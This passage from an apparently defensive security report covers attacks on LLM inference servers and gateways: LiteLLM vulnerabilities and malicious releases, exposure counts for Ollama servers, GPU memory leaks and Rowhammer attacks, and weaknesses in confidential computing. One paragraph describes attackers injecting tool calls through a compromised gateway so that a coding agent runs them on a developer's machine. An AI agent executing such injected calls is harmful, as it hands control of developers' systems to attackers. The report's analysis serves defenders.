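| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid key | Ran a command supplied for a connection test | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any valid key | Sent a provider's key to a server the user chose | 1.83.9 |
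| CVE-2026-59822 | No valid key | Continued with an empty user record after a key check failed | 1.84.0 |

Check Point advised operators to install version 1.83.9 or later, but version 1.83.9 still has the last flaw in the table, which lets strangers reach the tools connected to the gateway.

Attackers have used the connection-test flaw against real systems. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June. The security company Horizon3.ai had found that a flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses, could let an attacker skip the key check and run commands without an account. No details are public about the victims or whether the attackers combined the two flaws.

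A compromised gateway can also endanger the people who use it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of three flaws that gave a low-privilege user control of the server. The researchers then used the gateway to add tool calls to the model's replies. A coding agent such as Claude Code could carry out those calls on a developer's machine, even if the attacker could not reach that machine directly.

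Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. The cloud-security company Wiz found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM instances still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Updating the software may not secure these instances, because the operator also has to choose a new key. Wiz argues that companies should protect gateways as carefully as their most important systems.

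### Malicious releases of LiteLLM

In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM through the project's own channels. Operators who installed those versions ran the attackers' code, no matter how carefully they had configured the gateway.

On 24 March a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI that stole credentials. LiteLLM's developers trace the break-in to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that ran in their build system, where all the steps shared one environment. Trivy's developer, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack but hadn't revoked all the old ones at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua believes the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

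The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. In August the threat-intelligence company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, and another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These similar figures may come from the same data. The presence of a company's domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone used the stolen credentials to enter that company's systems.

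LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. It separated the build steps, signed its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, to publish. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in the week of the October attack the team had temporarily widened these publishing rights so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers.

On 21 October an attacker used the GitHub tokens of three LiteLLM engineers, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The approval step was meant to require a second person, but it failed because the attacker had both people's tokens. LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0, so its signature would have looked valid. A signature identifies the system that produced a package, but can't show whether an attacker controlled that system.

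The tokens apparently came from LiteLLM's internal copy of its gateway software, which anyone on the internet could reach. LiteLLM found an unexpected user account on this gateway and believes the attacker took the tokens from the gateway's logs. According to LiteLLM, Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, and a gateway that logs full responses will then store the token. How the attacker got in is unconfirmed, but LiteLLM suspects a recently patched flaw. If this account is right, one poorly protected gateway led to malicious code in the software that other companies use to run their own gateways.

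The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines. Some of the tests checked whether the credentials gave access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock. Wiz, which observed this, links it to *LLMjacking*, the use of stolen accounts to run models at someone else's expense.

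The Python package was available for 104 minutes and the container images for 154. An operator who waits a day before installing any new release would have avoided both the March and October versions. But waiting also delays security fixes, and an attacker found Sysdig's decoy less than 13 hours after the main advisory. An operator could wait a day for routine updates and install security fixes sooner, after checking what has changed. Even then, an attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

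LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations through a private registry before it publishes them, which gives those organisations time to update before the public advisory appears. Everyone else will wait longer for the fixes, and an attacker who obtains a private version could compare it with the public one to find the flaw.

### How many servers attackers can reach, and how many they have entered

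A server is *exposed* if strangers can connect to it, and *vulnerable* if it has a flaw or setting they could use against it. Someone *probes* a server by testing what it runs or whether an attack might work, and *compromises* it if an attack works. Counts of exposed servers and probes are large, but there is much less evidence about how many servers are vulnerable or compromised.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* is the most detailed study of exposure. SentinelLABS, part of the security software vendor SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which sells internet scan data. Their scans over 293 days found a cumulative total of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, but 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, so 23,000 is a better estimate of how many servers stay open for long.

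By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders can reach it only if someone has changed a setting, knowingly or not. More than half the hosts were on networks that include home internet providers. Home IP addresses often change, so the study may have counted some computers several times. Nearly half of all hosts advertised models that could call tools, which could let a stranger do more than generate text.

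The scans don't show how many of these servers had the memory leak that Cyera found, or whether anyone had broken into them. Cyera's figure of about 300,000 Ollama servers is also an estimate of exposure, and servers that had already installed version 0.17.1 wouldn't leak.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a much lower count from September. Researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. This count and the Ollama figures cover different software and periods, so the difference doesn't mean that exposure has fallen. A missing gate doesn't prove that a stranger could use the model. Intruder came closer to measuring that by sending a prompt to each Ollama server it tested.

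Honeypots provide most of the evidence on probing. GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days, so the total depends mostly on how persistent one or two scanners were.

Requests from those two addresses named more than 70 models and contained harmless prompts, such as a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise concludes that someone was looking for misconfigured gateways that would give them free access to commercial models. It describes the sender as a professional attacker because attempts to exploit more than 200 other flaws had come from the same addresses. That inference is reasonable, though different people can rent the same address at different times.

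In a separate campaign, someone tried to use Ollama's model-download feature for SSRF by giving it the address of an outside server instead of a model. GreyNoise thinks this was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports the same activity on other decoys in spring 2026 but attributes it to attackers. Zenity Labs, whose parent company sells security for AI agents, also recorded tens of thousands of requests between February and June that only checked whether a server was running and which models it had.

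A honeypot records what strangers try, but it has no real users or data, so it can't show how often the same attempts succeed elsewhere. GreyNoise warns operators of exposed servers that they are "likely already on someone's list". Its data makes this plausible, but being listed doesn't mean a server has been or will be compromised.

The evidence of actual compromise comes from individual incidents. CISA confirmed attacks on LiteLLM, Wiz saw an attacker use credentials stolen through the October release, and Oligo found hundreds of compromised Ray clusters. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of exposed servers that attackers have entered. Such an estimate would be hard to make because outsiders can't see inside the servers and many owners wouldn't notice an intruder who only used their model.

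Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measured. The measurements may still be accurate, and few others have the sensors to make them, but the companies have a reason to lead with the largest number, such as a cumulative total or a raw session count.

### Ordinary flaws or a separate problem?

Check Point says both LiteLLM flaws it published belong to well-understood classes of error. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, another security company, calls them "familiar application security failures" in Infosecurity Magazine. Nearly all the flaws described here are similarly familiar, and none of the repairs required research into language models. Programmers have long known to check permissions before changing a configuration, compare a file's stated size with its real size, and stop a server from fetching internal addresses.

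Insecure defaults, the first of three reasons people give for considering inference servers a special case, are a weaker argument than they seem. Ollama has no login, and LMDeploy accepted some administrative commands without one, but databases have also shipped without passwords, and developers can change a default in the next version.

The pace of development is harder to change. Engines have to support new models within days of release, which is how vLLM ended up with more than one way to bypass the same setting. New optimisations introduce errors, such as the crash in speculative decoding. Developers under time pressure also copy code from other projects, as they did in the ShadowMQ cases. However, the long list of flaws in 2026 partly reflects how many researchers were looking for them. No study compares inference engines with other software of similar size and age, so the claim that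 they have unusually many flaws is untested.

The strongest argument is the value of what these servers hold. A missing permission check in a gateway can expose every provider account a company has and let the attacker alter what its coding agents do, while the same mistake in an office wiki might expose only the wiki. Even a server with no secrets is worth attacking for time on its expensive accelerators. This may be why an attacker wrote a new attack for LMDeploy, which had only 7,798 GitHub stars, about a tenth as many as vLLM or Ollama, according to Sysdig.

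Ordinary security work would therefore prevent most of these attacks, but many companies don't apply it to their inference servers. Sysdig observes that teams often deploy engines without the usual security review, and that vulnerability scanners may not cover these engines until well after a flaw becomes public. LiteLLM is part of many other products, so a company may be running it without knowing. To install a fix within hours, a company needs a list of every engine and gateway it runs, including those inside software it bought.

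## Isolating tenants in GPU memory and hardware

An engine that serves many tenants holds all their text in one process, so a memory leak like Ollama's can expose all of it before any fix exists. Operators can limit the damage by giving tenants separate processes, virtual machines or GPUs. This reduces what tenants share, but it also loses some of the savings from batching and caching.

### From one process to one GPU each

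Cache salts provide the weakest separation, because they only keep tenants' entries apart inside a shared engine.

| Separation | What tenants still share | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache entries in one process | Engine memory, batches, scheduler, GPU | Cache reuse between tenants |
| Separate processes | Operating system, GPU driver, GPU | Also shared batches and the single copy of the weights |
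| Separate containers | The same as separate processes | About the same |
| Separate virtual machines on one GPU | The software that runs the virtual machines, GPU | Also memory for each operating system |
| GPU partitions | The chip and usually the host machine | Also the use of a neighbour's idle capacity |
| Whole GPUs | Possibly the host machine, and the network | Any time a tenant's GPU stands idle |

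Moving tenants from a shared process to separate ones leaves much less GPU memory for KV cache, because each process loads its own copy of the model. An 80 GB accelerator that holds one 16 GB copy of an 8B model has 64 GB left, enough for about 488,000 tokens of KV cache if the engine needs no other memory. Four processes leave only 16 GB, or 4 GB per tenant. That holds about 30,500 tokens, so the 100,000-token contract no longer fits.

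Decoding also slows down. At an H100's peak memory speed, reading the weights takes about 4.8 ms, and one read can serve a batch from all four tenants. Four separate processes need four reads, or about 19 ms, to produce the same tokens. The processes may also have to take turns. Some schedulers give each process 250 ms at a time, so a reply could stop for 750 ms while the other three tenants use the GPU.

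Containers give each process its own files and network settings, but they all share the host's operating system and GPU driver. A virtual machine has its own operating system, though several virtual machines can still share a GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the GPU itself, including its memory, into fixed partitions, so a tenant can't use spare memory in another tenant's partition.

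Software normally stops one process from reading another's GPU memory, but researchers have bypassed this protection in two ways. Both require the attacker to run their own program on the victim's GPU, which an ordinary API customer can't do because they only send text. The attacks matter more to operators who rent out GPU time or run customers' code, and to anyone whose worker has already been compromised.

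### Data left in local memory

A GPU contains many *compute units*, each with a small, fast *local memory* for numbers it needs repeatedly. On some GPUs, the next program to run could read what the previous one had left there. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that an attacker could use this to follow another user's conversation with a language model.

The researchers used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, about 5.5 MB in total. The victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model with llama.cpp. The attacker ran another process on the same machine that repeatedly copied the contents of local memory, collecting about 181 MB per query.

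The attacker could use fragments of the model's weights in that data to identify which public model the victim was using, then download the full weights. The attacker then looked for the input to the model's last layer, only about 4 KB per token, and repeated the final calculation to get the victim's output. The recovered text had some missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to follow.

For its test, Trail of Bits replaced one of llama.cpp's calculations with a version that kept the whole input in local memory. They say an attack on the original code is possible with more complicated mathematics, but they didn't demonstrate one. The test shows that the hardware leaked, but it is weaker evidence that an unmodified llama.cpp installation is vulnerable.

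Researchers tested 11 devices and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were unaffected, and the Intel hardware tested didn't leak. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and also lists AMD's MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, as affected.

The leak worked between Docker containers and between users of a shared Linux server. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way, but couldn't confirm it.

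The fix is to clear local memory before another program can run. Some AMD drivers already cleared it with a separate GPU program, but an attacker's program could run just before that one. According to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD created an operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them. An operator with one engine per GPU presumably loses little by using this mode. Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm released a firmware patch for some devices, and Imagination updated its driver software.

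### Flipping bits in another tenant's memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and arrange the cells in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change their bits, an effect called *Rowhammer*. The chip refreshes its charges many times a second, so an attacker must change a bit before the next refresh.

Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped eight bits across four memory banks, with about 30 hours of testing per bank. Tests on an A100 and a laptop RTX 3080 found no flips.

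One flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit. The 16-bit format in these tests represents a typical weight as

$$\pm\,2^{\,e-15}\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

where $e$ is a five-bit exponent and $m$ holds the remaining digits. The top bit of $e$ is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In the worst case, a single flip reduced the accuracy of an image classifier from 80% to 0.02%.

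The attacker shared the GPU with the victim and first had to get the victim's weights onto a faulty memory cell. This was possible because the memory-management software immediately reused any memory the attacker released. Two of the four bit flips tested affected less important bits and had almost no effect on the model. All five models were image classifiers, so the results don't show how much damage one flip would do to a language model.

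In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked the GPU's *page tables*, which translate the addresses a process uses into physical locations in memory. By corrupting their own process's table, they could read and change any data on the card. They stole cryptographic keys from another process and copied a language model's weights.

The attackers also gained root access to the host computer, even though it had an active IOMMU, which limits the parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. They did this by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to change and Nvidia's driver trusted. This worked even without other tenants on the GPU, so giving an untrusted customer a whole card doesn't necessarily protect the host.

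Both attacks required *error-correcting code* (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU correct one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of memory in the GPUHammer tests. The GPUBreach paper identified two cloud providers that left it off by default on cards of this kind. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn ECC on.

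That advice is no longer enough for some cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to concentrate an attack on the rows next to the target, whereas earlier attacks directed much of their effort at decoys that divert the chip's built-in defence.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per GB with ECC off | Root access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Not attempted |
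| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | With ECC off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | With ECC on, on the A6000 |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. Two wrong bits cause an error that crashes everything on these GPUs. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered 23.5 such errors per day of hammering, or one every 1.02 hours. If a cloud provider needs 0.3 hours to restart the machine each time, the GPU is unavailable for

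$$\frac{0.3}{1.02+0.3} \approx 22.7\%$$

of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective and so qualified for replacement.

With ECC on, three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere, so the GPU "corrects" a fourth bit and continues with bad data. The researchers used such an error to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, they could also gain root access using a double error, because the GPU kept running for up to 10 ms after detecting it. The attack took under two minutes, after about four days of preparation on the same card.

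The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper shows this only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't let customers turn ECC on.

GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including the L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. This is somewhat reassuring for large LLM services, which mostly use data-centre accelerators with a different type of memory. But neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor lists the H100 among its test cards, and a stronger attack might work where these failed. The A100 has the same weakness against triple errors, which would matter if someone found a way to cause them.

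OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. It tells operators to check that ECC and the IOMMU are both on, starting with shared machines that use GDDR6 cards. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors. Better protection has to come from new memory chips or stronger error correction. Until then, operators with these cards should avoid sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other.

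Giving each tenant its own GPU partition or a whole GPU prevents the direct attack on another tenant's weights. Lin and colleagues explain that tenants then have no data in the same memory bank, so one tenant can't hammer rows next to another's.

### Keeping the operator out

Even a tenant with a whole GPU has to trust the operator, whose administrators can normally read the machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to remove most of that trust. It runs the engine in a protected virtual machine and lets the customer check the software before sending any data. For the lawyer's contract, it works like this:

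1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. The GPU accepts work only from that virtual machine, and the two encrypt what they send each other.
2. As the machine starts, it *measures* each piece of software by adding its hash to a running total, $m_i = H(m_{i-1}, \text{component}_i)$. Like vLLM's chained block hashes, the final value changes if any component does.
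3. The engine's virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and a random number supplied by the lawyer's application, which shows that the report is new. The GPU signs a report about itself. This is *remote attestation*.
4. The application checks that the signatures lead back to the chip manufacturers and that the measurements match software it has approved.
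5. It then encrypts the contract so that only that virtual machine can read it. A company can release the key to its secret model weights in the same way.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies this idea to servers that use Apple's own chips. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose software measurements appear in a public log can decrypt it, which prevents Apple from secretly giving one user different software. Apple designed the servers to delete the request after answering it and to prevent its administrators from logging in and reading it.

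Tinfoil, the inference provider that warned about shared caches, runs open models on Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's system assigns one or more whole GPUs to each protected virtual machine. The operator therefore can't split a GPU among several protected virtual machines, but the inference engine inside each one can still batch requests from many customers.

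The added delay depends mainly on how much data the processor and GPU exchange. The contract is only about 394 KB as text, so encrypting it takes almost no time. Encrypting its KV cache for a move to host memory could take longer than recomputing the cache, as with transfers between machines. An engine that keeps its cache on the GPU should therefore slow down much less than one that regularly moves it to host memory.

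The gateway also can't run a semantic cache or choose an engine by prefix if it can't read the prompt. The operator has to either move those functions into protected machines, where customers must approve their code too, or do without them.

### What an attestation report proves

A valid attestation report shows that a chip with a genuine signing key measured particular software, but not that the software is safe. A copy of LMCache with the flaw that JFrog found would still produce a valid measurement.

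Confidential computing doesn't prevent timing leaks, because two customers of the same protected engine can still share its prefix cache. The session bug that showed ChatGPT users each other's data would have the same effect inside a protected machine. A network observer could also still see the packet sizes of a streamed reply.

Customers need a way to match a measurement to reviewed code. One way is to publish source code that anyone can build into the same program. Each security update changes the measurement, so the list of approved versions has to change too. If old versions stay on the list, an operator could start one with a known flaw and exploit the flaw to gain access.

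Attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the GPU. NVIDIA warned that, with some driver versions, Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after repairing a fault in their memory. A later driver fixes this. Customers who see many false alarms may start to ignore failures, and then the check offers little protection.

### Attacks with access to the machine

Attestation also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, recovered such keys from Intel and AMD servers. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Because the encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, they could use the repetitions to work out a key. Two other attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, used similar devices on older DDR4 memory.

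An attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. This rules out ordinary customers and most intruders, but not a dishonest data-centre operator, one of the parties that confidential computing is supposed to keep out. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

With a stolen key, the attacker can sign a false report that approved software is running in a protected machine. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which rely on the processor's protection. The attacker needs to open only one server, because the forged reports can describe software running anywhere until the manufacturer revokes the key. A customer could accept reports only from machines in a data centre whose physical security it trusts, but would then be relying on an operator again.
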